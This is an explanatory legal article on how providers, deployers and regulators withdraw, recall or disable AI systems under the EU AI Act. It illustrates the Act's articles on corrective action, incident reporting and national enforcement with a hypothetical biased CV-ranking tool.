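# Withdrawal and Recall of AI Systems by Order of Regulators under the EU AI Act

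## What do withdrawal and recall mean for an AI system?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. It bans a handful of AI practices, sets strict requirements for uses that lawmakers judged high-risk, and adds duties for the companies behind general-purpose models. Like most EU product laws, it also lets public authorities take a system off the market, which is called withdrawal, or away from those already using it, which is called recall. Both terms come from the law on toys, machinery and electrical goods, where they have a physical meaning, and the drafters of the AI Act had to adapt recall for software.

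Withdrawal and recall are measures under market law that determine whether a company may keep supplying an AI system and whether its customers may keep it. They are different from the stop button that Article 14(4)(e) of the Act requires in high-risk systems so that a human overseer can halt them.

### A product law

Article 1 of the Act, reprinted in the legal archive AGORA, names better functioning of the internal market as the law's first purpose, alongside the uptake of trustworthy AI and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The first item it lists in the Act's contents is a set of common rules for putting AI systems on the market and using them, which is the language of product regulation. *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025), a commentary on Article 74, places the Act within the New Legislative Framework,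 the EU's common template for product rules. Under that template, the maker shows that a product meets the requirements, and national authorities check products on sale and act against those that fail.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) sets out the general powers of market surveillance authorities in one text, rather than separately in each product law. Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends that regulation to AI. Its references to a "product" must be read as including every AI system within the Act's scope, and its references to an "economic operator" as including everyone the Act counts as an operator. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou observe that the rule on "product" prevents any argument over whether an AI system is a product.

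The second may matter more in practice. In the law on goods, someone who buys a drill and uses it at work is normally an end user, with none of the duties of the firms that made and sold it. But organisations that use AI systems at work are operators under the Act, so an authority can address a demand to the employer who uses a hiring tool as well as to the company that sold it.

As Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou explain, the older regulation applies only where the AI Act has no specific rule of its own, so where both define recall, the AI Act's definition should govern for AI. Most AI systems carry no specific requirements under the Act, but authorities may still use the older regulation's powers against any that presents a risk, according to recital 156 in the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*).

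Product law may not suit AI systems well. Using existing authorities saves money and time, as Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou acknowledge, but they also cite legal scholar Lilian Edwards's warning that bodies used to dealing with product safety might take an "oversimplified view" of how AI systems work. While a faulty heater is faulty wherever it is used, a hiring tool may do little harm at one employer and a good deal at another, depending on who applies and how closely the staff check its rankings. The courts have also given little guidance. When Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou wrote, no national court had referred a question about the 2019 regulation to the EU's Court of Justice, although the regulation had applied since 2021.

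### Systems, models and the people around them

Article 3 of the Act contains seventy definitions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces as amended by the Digital Omnibus, a law of July 2026. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs (predictions, content, recommendations, decisions) that can influence its surroundings. In everyday terms, it is the working product, such as a chatbot or a credit-scoring program.

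A general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model, is a component that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Someone still has to add an interface and other software to make a usable system, and this is often a different company from the one that trained the model.

The Act sorts the people involved by what they do:

- A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge.
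- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer.
- An importer is a person or firm in the EU that puts on the market a system bearing the name of a company from outside it.
- A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available, such as a reseller.

"Operator" is the collective word for all of them, and it also takes in authorised representatives and product manufacturers.

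The Act has separate terms for the ways a system can reach its users. "Making available on the market" means any supply for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. "Placing on the market" is the first such supply. "Putting into service" means that a provider supplies a system directly to a deployer for first use, or starts using the system itself, in either case for its intended purpose.

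The terms "placing on the market" and "putting into service" are broad. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices count every means of supply as placing on the market, including access through a cloud service or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. A program can thus be on the market even if no customer downloads it. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the same guidelines treat a company that builds a tool and uses it in-house as putting it into service.

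### From returning goods to disabling software

For physical goods, the two measures are easy to tell apart. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, a withdrawal is meant to prevent a product still in the supply chain, such as a pram in a warehouse, from being made available on the market. A recall is meant to bring back a product that an end user already has.

The AI Act's definition of withdrawal, in Article 3(17), is the goods definition with "AI system" in place of "product". The definition of recall, in Article 3(16), differs more from its goods counterpart. According to the *Article 3* page on the European Commission's official service desk, recall covers both return to the provider and "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. The Omnibus did not change either definition.

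Without the addition, recall would mean only "return", which would be close to meaningless for online software because the program runs on the provider's own servers and the employer has no copy to send back. Even when the employer does have a copy, returning it achieves nothing if the employer keeps another.

EU law already allowed authorities to require companies to disable dangerous products before the AI Act. Article 16(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 lists destroying a product or "otherwise rendering it inoperable" as a corrective action separate from withdrawal and recall. If a company fails to act, Article 16(5) requires the authority to ensure that the product is withdrawn or recalled, or that its supply is prohibited or restricted, but it does not mention making the product inoperable. Because the AI Act includes disabling in its definition of recall, it appears to add disabling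 to the measures in Article 16(5) for AI systems. No court has confirmed this reading, but it follows from giving the Act's own definition priority.

Both definitions depend on the aim of a measure, so an order to remove a tool from every employer's servers is a recall even if some copies survive. The AI definition refers to deployers, whereas the goods definition refers to end users. A person who uses an AI program at home for private purposes is an end user but not a deployer. Read literally, the AI definition therefore covers removing a program from office computers but not from private laptops. This may be an oversight. It matters little for an online service, which stops working for everyone when the provider switches it off. For software on a private machine, an authority might have to rely on the older regulation's power to have a product made inoperable. The definitions also do not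 mention general-purpose models, and the Act does not define recall for them elsewhere.

Authorities can also prohibit or restrict supply, but neither law defines "prohibit" or "restrict". In ordinary usage, a prohibition ends supply altogether and a restriction allows it within limits. Such limits might include conditions that a company must meet before it makes a product available, since setting such conditions is on the list in Article 16(3).

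### One tool, sold in two forms

Suppose a company in Lyon develops a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. Large employers buy the program as a package and install it on their own servers, while small ones subscribe to a website and upload CVs there. In both cases the company is the provider and the employers are deployers. A dealer who resells the package is a distributor. If the company were in Toronto, the EU firm that first sold the package in the EU under the company's brand would be an importer.

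Suppose the program marks down applicants with gaps in their careers, most of whom are women who took time off to raise children. The mildest remedy is for the company to correct the ranking method and send out an update. On the website, the update takes effect for every subscriber at once, but each employer with the installed package has to apply it. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, this is a corrective action, and it is a "voluntary measure" when the company does it unprompted.

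A restriction would let the company keep selling the program on certain terms. An authority might allow it to sort applications by vacancy but not to score the applicants. The company could switch off scoring centrally on the website. It could also remove scoring from new copies of the installed version, but copies sold last year would keep scoring applicants unless the order covered them too.

Withdrawal is simple for software that customers install. The provider closes the download page and the dealer stops selling the program. An employer who installed it last year can keep using it to rank applicants, because withdrawal applies only to copies still in the supply chain.

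The terms are harder to apply to the website. Withdrawal clearly stops new subscriptions, but the definitions do not settle whether it also cuts off existing subscribers. One could argue that it does, because the company supplies the service anew each time it lets them in, but one could equally argue that they already have the system, so cutting them off is a recall. A careful authority would order both withdrawal and recall to avoid the dispute.

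A recall applies to the copies and accounts that employers already have. For the installed package, "return" might mean handing back installation files and licences, though the useful step would be removing the program from the employer's servers. Taking it out of service would mean that the personnel department stops using it in hiring, even if the files stay on a disk. Disabling it would mean that it no longer runs, for instance because the company has cancelled a licence key that the program checks at start-up. If the package has no such check, the company cannot disable it remotely and depends on each employer to act. For the website, the company can disable the ranking function or close the accounts itself. Return makes no sense there, since the subscribers never had a copy.

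The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" fit least well when an employer has built a tool for itself. There is no supply chain to withdraw the tool from and no outside provider to return it to. The natural measure is to prohibit the employer from putting it into service or, if it is already running, to have it taken out of service.

### Who can act

The provider can always withdraw or recall a system on its own initiative. Among public authorities, the role falls by default to the national market surveillance authority, but which body that is depends on how the system is used. As Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou explain, financial supervisors normally take the role for high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services, and data protection authorities take it for certain systems in policing, migration and justice. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

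Some systems instead fall under the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its decisions are legally the Commission's, because the Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, gives the Office exclusive competence over two kinds of system. The first runs on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and products under other EU safety laws. The second is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

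Which authority oversees the CV program depends on whose model it uses. If the Lyon company licenses a general-purpose model from an unrelated firm, the national authority is in charge. If the company trained the model itself, it answers to the AI Office, while the unrelated employers who use the program still answer to their national authorities. A recall could then require both the AI Office and the national authorities, because it concerns systems that deployers already have.

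| Who | For which AI systems | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Its own | Repair, withdraw, disable or recall the system, without waiting for an order |
| A national market surveillance authority | Those on its national market, apart from what the AI Office supervises | Require an operator to take corrective action; prohibit or restrict supply; order withdrawal or recall |
| The Commission, through the AI Office | Those that run on the same provider's or group's own general-purpose model, with exceptions; those that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine | Use the same powers as a national authority, against the provider and against deployers in its corporate group |

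## When must a provider pull its own system without being ordered to?

Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to act once it has reason to think the system does not comply with the Act, without waiting for a complaint or a letter from an authority.

No provider has this duty yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

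### The basic duty

According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider must act if it considers, or has "reason to consider", that a high-risk system it has supplied does not conform to the Act. Suppose an engineer at the Lyon company tests the CV program and finds that it marks down applicants with career gaps. If the managers accept the finding, the company considers the program non-compliant, and if they file the test report unread, it still has reason to. The company must act in either case, even if the program has not harmed anyone.

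*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), which translates parts of the Act into formal logic, treats Article 20 as a fallback duty that arises once a provider has broken its Article 16 duty to ensure that its high-risk systems comply. On that reading, a prompt recall does not cancel the original breach. Article 20's wording is slightly broader, because it also requires a provider to act on a well-founded suspicion before anyone has established a breach.

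Article 20 requires the provider to take corrective action "immediately" but doesn't set a number of days. If the Lyon company has to retrain its ranking method, the work could take weeks, and it would be hard to call the response immediate if the program kept scoring applicants in the meantime. The company would probably have to switch scoring off before starting the repair.

Article 20 lists four responses: bringing the system into conformity, withdrawing it, disabling it and recalling it. It lists disabling separately, although recall already includes it. The article does not rank the responses, and the provider chooses among them "as appropriate". One fault may require several at once. The Lyon company might disable scoring on its website, stop the dealer from selling the package, and send an update to employers who installed it last year. If many of those employers ignored the update,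 the company would have to consider a recall.

The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, the importers and its authorised representative (the agent in the EU that a provider from outside must appoint). For the installed package, this notice may be the company's most important step, because the company relies on the employers to act.

A provider must inform market surveillance authorities of non-compliance only where the system presents a risk. In the Commission's summary at the top of the page, this duty covers non-compliance in general, but the article itself is narrower. A provider that finds and repairs a harmless fault needs to tell only its customers.

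### When the system presents a risk

Article 20(2) adds duties for a system that presents a risk under Article 79(1), which broadly means a danger to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer if a deployer reported the problem. It must also inform the competent market surveillance authorities, and any independent testing body (a "notified body") that certified the system, of the nature of the non-compliance and any corrective action.

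A program that lowers women's scores for time spent raising children puts a fundamental right at risk, so the Lyon company could not deal with the problem privately.

The basic duty applies to a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant, but the duty to inform the authorities is narrower and applies only once the provider "becomes aware" of the risk. A company that avoided looking into a fault could therefore breach the basic duty and still argue that it never had to inform the authorities. No court has ruled on that argument.

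### Importers, distributors and deployers

Importers' duties apply mainly before a system is sold. Article 23 of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires an importer to check before the first sale that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements), drawn up the technical documentation and appointed an authorised representative, and that the system bears the CE marking, the maker's sign of conformity. An importer with sufficient reason to consider the system non-compliant, or its documents falsified, must not sell it until the problem is fixed. If the system presents a risk, the importer must inform the provider, the representative and the authorities. Article 23 does not require an importer to withdraw or recall copies already sold, though the importer must cooperate with any authority that acts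 against those copies.

Article 24 does place such a duty on distributors. A distributor that has reason to consider a system non-compliant, on the information it has, must stop supplying it. For systems already supplied, it must take corrective action itself or make sure that the provider, the importer or another operator does. If the system presents a risk, the distributor must also inform the provider or importer and the authorities. It is odd that a distributor has a greater duty than the importer that brought the system into the EU. In practice a distributor cannot retrain a ranking method, so it would stop selling the system and press the provider to act.

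Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that an authorised representative must end its mandate if it has reason to consider that the provider is breaching the Act. A provider outside the EU that is left without a representative is also in breach. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, an authority can have the system withdrawn or recalled if that breach persists.

Deployers can act fastest because they can simply stop using the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the authority. The threshold is low because the text requires only that use "may" result in a risk, and it makes no exception for an employer that depends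 on the tool. However, the duty to suspend covers only use that follows the instructions, so it does not literally apply if the danger arises because the personnel department ignores them.

An employer's suspension binds only that employer, and other customers keep using the program until they or the provider act. Article 26 does not specify when the employer may start using it again. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found none with a complete account of when a stopped system may resume.

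### How problems come to light

These duties all depend on somebody noticing the fault. Article 72 therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life and checking whether it still meets the requirements. Recital 155, which Hannes Snellman reproduces, states that monitoring is key for systems that keep learning after sale, since they can develop faults that earlier testing would not have found.

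The monitoring follows a written plan, but the Act leaves its contents largely open. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that little is known about the plan beyond its scope and some general recommendations. The Commission was due to set a binding template by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced the template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers have to comply.

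The Lyon company can see every ranking the CV program makes on its website, but to monitor the installed package it depends on what employers send back. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform providers only "where relevant".

If monitoring fails to reveal a problem, the provider's next source of information is a serious incident. Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. Only the fundamental rights outcome lacks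 the word "serious", so on its face even a small breach counts.

The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. The deadline depends on the outcome of the incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page.

| What happened | When the provider must report | Latest date after it becomes aware |
|---|---|---|
| A person died | As soon as it establishes or suspects that the system was the cause | 10 days |
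| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Immediately | 2 days |
| A "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | Immediately | 2 days |
| Any other serious incident | As soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days |

Providers have more time to report a death than a power cut, possibly because a failing grid can affect many people within hours, while the cause of a single death often takes longer to establish. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

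If the CV program unlawfully discriminated against women in France, that would probably be a serious incident, and the company would have 15 days to report it. If the program had done the same to applicants in Spain and Poland, it might count as a widespread infringement, and the company would have two days. If the company had trained the underlying model itself, it would report to the AI Office instead.

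The time limits start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. This could mean that a deployer's knowledge starts the provider's deadline, even if the deployer doesn't tell the provider. It could also apply only when the deployer makes the report itself, as Article 26 requires when it cannot reach the provider. The second reading seems fairer, because under the first a provider could miss a deadline it didn't know had started.

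After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days to take measures. During the investigation, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes unless it has informed the authorities first. This can conflict with the duty to correct faults immediately, since an update to a website can overwrite the version that caused the harm. A careful provider would keep a copy of the faulty version, or disable the function and report before changing anything.

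Sources disagree about when incident reporting begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not expressly postpone the article. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates as for the other duties on high-risk systems. The bank's reading is more workable because only providers of high-risk systems have to report, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

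The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by August 2025. The European Commission (2025) published a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft in August 2026.

### The provider as judge in its own case

Article 20 leaves the provider to decide whether its own system conforms, though the provider has the most to lose from that decision. If the Lyon company finds that its program does not conform, it pays for the repair, may lose subscribers, and has to tell employers that the rankings they relied on were unfair. For most uses in Annex III, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a recall means contradicting a declaration it signed.

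Several features of the Act discourage providers from doing nothing. Because "reason to consider" is enough to trigger the duty, a provider cannot excuse itself by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. The monitoring duty also produces records that an authority can later request. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), which examined the Commission's original proposal, pointed out that providers could face penalties for failing to act and communicate openly as well as for non-compliance itself. A provider that acts early also chooses the remedy, but if it waits, an authority may choose a recall where an earlier update would have been enough.

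The strength of these pressures depends on how likely somebody is to find out. Deployers and dealers can report to an authority without the provider's consent, but an employer that reports must stop using the tool, and a dealer that reports must stop selling it. The rejected applicants have the strongest interest in a correction but are unlikely to see how the program ranked them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act gives citizens no private right of action, so they cannot sue a provider under it, though they can complain to an authority.

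The same paper finds no specific requirement that providers of AI systems report the results of their incident investigations. Where Article 20's risk duties apply, the authority at least learns the nature of the non-compliance and what the provider did about it. But it may never learn why the fault arose, and it would need to know that to look for the same fault in a competitor's product.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, also criticises Article 73 for requiring a report only after harm has occurred. If an attacker takes control of an AI agent but has done no damage yet, there is no serious incident to report. Article 20 narrows this gap by requiring providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities of a known risk before any harm occurs, but only if the provider accepts that the weakness amounts to a risk. *AI Incident Monitoring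 through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending Article 73 to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most serious to 15 days for the least serious. That would warn authorities earlier but give them many more reports to sort through.

A wider duty would not help much if companies failed to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* identifies fear of exposing intellectual property as one reason for under-reporting and points to EU aviation law as a better model. That law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment of those who report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting schemes may work better with safe harbours, which protect those who come forward. The AI Act offers providers no such protection. A provider that reports itself informs the body that can order a recall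 or impose a fine, although authorities take self-reporting into account when setting the fine.

No record yet exists of how providers behave under Article 20. The closest evidence comes from Perez, who used two language models to code reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of 1,213 cases. Where a stop had been possible and the harm was informational, economic or societal, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. A biased hiring website fits that description, because the company could switch it off in minutes if it had to. Article 20 will create the legal duty, but the company will still be the first to decide whether it applies.

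### Systems outside Article 20

Article 20 covers only high-risk systems, so it does not require the provider of an ordinary customer-service chatbot to withdraw the product, even if the provider knows of a serious fault. The authorities' power is broader and covers any system that presents a risk. Other laws, such as the EU's general rules on unsafe consumer products, impose a similar duty on providers in some of the cases that Article 20 leaves out.

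Providers also have some say in whether their systems count as high-risk, because Article 6(3) lets them conclude that a system used in an Annex III field poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt. According to Steptoe, the provider must still register the system in the EU database, which gives authorities a record to check. If the conclusion is wrong, the provider is unlikely to consider a recall under an article it believes does not apply.

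Older systems are also mostly exempt. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date in 2027 or 2028, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. So a company that sells the CV program in 2026 and never redesigns it could stay outside Article 20 indefinitely.

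The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime for high-risk products. The Commission must write rules for AI in machinery that reflect the Act's articles on monitoring and incident reporting, but they need not reflect Article 20. The practical loss is probably small, since machinery law imposes its own duty on manufacturers to correct, withdraw or recall.

Article 20 does not cover general-purpose models, because they are not AI systems. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that these reports are due "without undue delay" rather than by a fixed deadline.

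## How does a national authority order an AI system off the market?

A national authority usually has to give a company the chance to fix or remove an AI system before banning it. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, the authority first investigates the system and then demands that the company correct it. If the company does not comply, the authority bans the system from its national market. The ban extends to the rest of the EU if nobody entitled to object does so in time, or if the European Commission upholds it after an objection.

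The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) calls this a hybrid model, in which national authorities enforce the rules on AI systems with support and advice from central bodies. The Article 79 procedure is not limited to the provider's home country, so a Dutch authority can act against a Belgian company whose app is on the Dutch market. For some systems, the AI Office acts instead of the national authority. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed several neighbouring articles but not Articles 79 to 83.

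### What counts as a risk

Article 79 applies to AI systems that present a risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, the article takes its definition of such systems from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 but narrows it. Under that regulation, a product presents a risk if it could harm interests such as health, consumer protection or the environment more than is reasonable and acceptable. Article 79 counts only risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so an AI system that harms the environment without endangering anyone would probably fall outside it.

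The potential for harm is enough, even if nobody has been harmed. But the definition tolerates some risk, depending on the product's intended purpose and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. Suppose the Lyon company's CV program sometimes misreads a badly scanned page. An applicant could miss out on an interview as a result, but a tired recruiter could make the same mistake, and an authority might accept the risk. Systematically lower scores for women who took time off to raise children would be much harder to defend. The company would also struggle to defend itself by pointing to a manual that tells employers to check every ranking, since it is foreseeable that busy personnel departments won't.

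### From suspicion to finding

An authority must evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk. The Act does not define the phrase, but the standard must be lower than proof, because the evaluation is meant to test the suspicion. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 suggests where such reasons may come from, since it requires authorities to consider consumer complaints, media reports, information from other authorities and the company's past record when they decide what to check.

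The authority must evaluate the system against all the Act's requirements and pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. A suspected risk is enough to open an evaluation, but the authority has to find a breach of the Act before it can order anything under Article 79. Suppose the French authority suspects the CV program of bias and finds none, but discovers that the program doesn't keep the logs the Act requires of high-risk systems. Under the article's wording, the authority must still demand a correction, but it could not easily justify a recall, because the 2019 regulation requires authorities to use their powers in proportion to the actual or potential harm. If the program is biased but meets every requirement, the authority has to use Article 82 instead.

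A national authority may have little need to assess risk separately when an AI system is used for a practice that Article 5 prohibits. A recital in the Act's preamble, reprinted by Springlex (2024), applies the procedure to prohibited systems without further condition, but to systems that breach the transparency rules only if they also present a risk.

Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation. An authority with few technical staff could spend a year on it without breaching the article, and none of the later time limits would have started.

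### What investigators can demand

Authorities can learn a good deal without the company's help. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 lets them inspect companies unannounced, obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The European Commission's *Article 74* page adds that they may use these powers remotely for AI. An inspector could subscribe to the Lyon company's website as an ordinary employer and upload pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a two-year career gap. If the program consistently ranks the CV with the gap lower, the inspector has strong evidence before the company knows about the investigation.

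The authority would still need the company's records to find out why. Providers of high-risk systems must give authorities full access to the documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system. Those data might show that the company trained its program on past hiring decisions that already disfavoured women. Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to check whether the system meets the Act's core requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted testing and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

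Under the 2019 regulation, authorities can also enter business premises and require details of the distribution network and the number of products on the market. An authority recalling the installed version of the CV program needs those details to know which employers have it. Member states may require authorities to involve another public body or get a court's approval before using these powers, so the same inspection could take longer in one country than in another.

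A company's records are often in a different country from the people its system affects. If the Polish authority investigates the CV program and cannot get information from the company in Lyon, it can ask the French authority, which has 30 days to supply the relevant information. The French authority may refuse if the request would substantially impair its own work. Authorities can also use each other's evidence without further formalities. If a category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in two or more member states, authorities may propose a joint investigation, coordinated by the AI Office.

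### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

If the authority identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body, and cooperate fully with them. These bodies can take part in deciding whether a system breaches the Act, but only the market surveillance authority can order a correction or withdrawal under Article 79.

The Omnibus rewrote Article 77, which governs these bodies' access to documents. They now request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for them where necessary. An equality body that wants to see the CV program's test results therefore depends on the authority, which must pass them on without undue delay. The cooperation should help both sides, because an equality body knows when lower scores for career gaps amount to sex discrimination and the authority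 may not know this.

### The demand for correction

If the authority finds a breach, it must require the relevant operator to correct the system, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law that applies to the system sets a shorter limit. Article 79 does not specify when the 15 days start. The natural reading is that they start when the operator receives the demand, because it doesn't know what it has to do until then.

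Before making the demand, the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent. In an ordinary case, the company therefore has up to five working weeks between notice of the planned demand and the deadline for obeying it.

If the Lyon company can't retrain its ranking method within 15 working days, it must disable scoring in the meantime or risk a ban. The authority can allow much less time, since 15 working days is the maximum.

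Under Article 79(4), the operator must take corrective action for all the systems concerned that it has made available anywhere in the EU. If the Lyon company obeys a French demand to remove its program, it must also remove the program in Spain and Poland. Compliance by the company is the quickest way to get a system off the whole EU market, because nobody else has to approve the removal and there is no waiting period.

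### Provisional measures

If the operator does not take adequate action in time, the authority must impose its own measures. It can prohibit or restrict supplying the system or putting it into service, withdraw it from the national market, or recall it. The Act calls these measures provisional because other authorities and the Commission can still challenge them, but they apply in the authority's own country in the meantime.

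The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states of the measures without undue delay. The notification has to identify the system and its supply chain, describe the alleged breach and the risk, and include the company's arguments. The authority must also state whether the breach has one or more of four causes, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* sets out in full:

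- The system breaks an Article 5 prohibition.
- A high-risk system fails the Act's requirements for such systems.
- The technical standards that the provider followed are themselves flawed.
- The system breaches the transparency rules in Article 50, for instance by not telling people that they are talking to a machine.

A breach of Article 5 shortens the periods that follow. This could lead to a dispute if one authority bans an app as a prohibited practice and another thinks the app is lawful, because the Act does not specify whose view decides how long the second authority has to object. A careful authority would object within the shorter period.

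### How a national ban becomes EU-wide

Other national authorities and the Commission have three months from receiving the notification to object to the ban, or 30 days if the system breaks an Article 5 prohibition. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified, and the authorities in the other member states must take suitable measures on their own markets without undue delay. The company cannot object in this procedure, but it keeps its other procedural rights.

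If an authority objects, or the Commission considers the ban contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the authority and the company and decides whether the measure is justified. According to the European Commission's *Article 81* page, it has six months from the original notification to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. The time for objections starts on the same date, so if an authority objects on the last permitted day, the Commission has only about three months left, or 30 days for a prohibited practice.

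If the Commission upholds the ban, all member states must take appropriate restrictive measures, such as requiring the system's withdrawal. If it rejects the ban, the authority that imposed it must lift it. If the Commission upholds the ban but attributes the breach to flawed technical standards, it must also start the EU's procedure for dealing with such standards, since other companies that followed them could have the same problem. Article 81 does not specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline. Presumably the ban would stay in force in the country that imposed it, and the other member states would have no decision to follow.

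Other authorities may not have to wait that long. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, if one authority decides that a product is non-compliant, the others must presume the same unless their own investigation led to the opposite conclusion. A Spanish authority could therefore open its own case against the CV program as soon as it heard about the French ban, and use the French evidence. This would save it work, but it would still have to give the company a hearing and time to correct the problem.

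### Serious risks and incident reports

The 2019 regulation also has a faster procedure for products that present a serious risk. A risk is serious if the likelihood and severity of the harm require rapid intervention, even if the effects are not immediate. Authorities must prohibit the supply of such a product or, if nothing else would remove the risk, have it withdrawn or recalled. They must base the decision on an assessment of the hazard and its likelihood, and they cannot call a risk serious merely because a safer product exists.

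When a matter is too urgent for a hearing, the authority can act first, so a prohibition can take effect on the day the authority discovers the problem. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

The procedure comes from laws on physical goods, where a serious risk usually means fire, poisoning or injury, but it probably also covers serious threats to fundamental rights. The regulation's definition of a product presenting a risk includes harm to other public interests that the relevant product law protects, and the AI Act protects fundamental rights. A company could still argue that a biased ranking is less urgent than a fire risk, and no court has settled the point.

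If the danger extends beyond one country, the authority must immediately notify the Commission through RAPEX, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. The alert informs other countries, but the rules on serious risk contain no timetable for objections and decisions like the one in the AI Act. An authority that wants its ban to bind the rest of the EU would be wise to start the Article 79 procedure at the same time.

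A serious-incident report can also force an authority to act within seven days. According to the European Commission, the measures it must take are those that the 2019 regulation provides for serious risks. A report does not automatically lead to withdrawal. The authority must decide within the week whether the incident reveals a serious risk and, if so, what would remove it. If the Lyon company has already disabled scoring everywhere, the authority may have nothing left to order.

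The seven-day limit is too short for the hearing to which the company is normally entitled, because ten working days take at least two weeks. To order a withdrawal within the week, the authority must rely on the urgency exception and hear the company afterwards. Even if the authority takes no action, it must immediately inform the Commission of the incident.

### Three other grounds for an order

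Articles 80, 82 and 83 cover situations that do not fit Article 79. They differ mainly in what the authority has to prove and in whether its decision can bind other countries.

| Article | What the authority must find | Time to correct | If the problem persists | Effect in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | A system it suspected of presenting a risk breaches the Act | At most 15 working days | Provisional national ban, withdrawal or recall | Binding if nobody objects or the Commission upholds it |
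| 80 | The provider wrongly classed a high-risk system as not high-risk | Set by the authority, with no maximum | The same measures as under Article 79, plus fines | The same as under Article 79 |
| 82 | A high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | Set by the authority, with no maximum | Not specified in the article | The Commission decides whether the measure is justified, with no deadline |
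| 83 | A formal failing, such as a missing CE marking | Set by the authority, with no maximum | Restriction, prohibition, withdrawal or recall | Not specified in the article |

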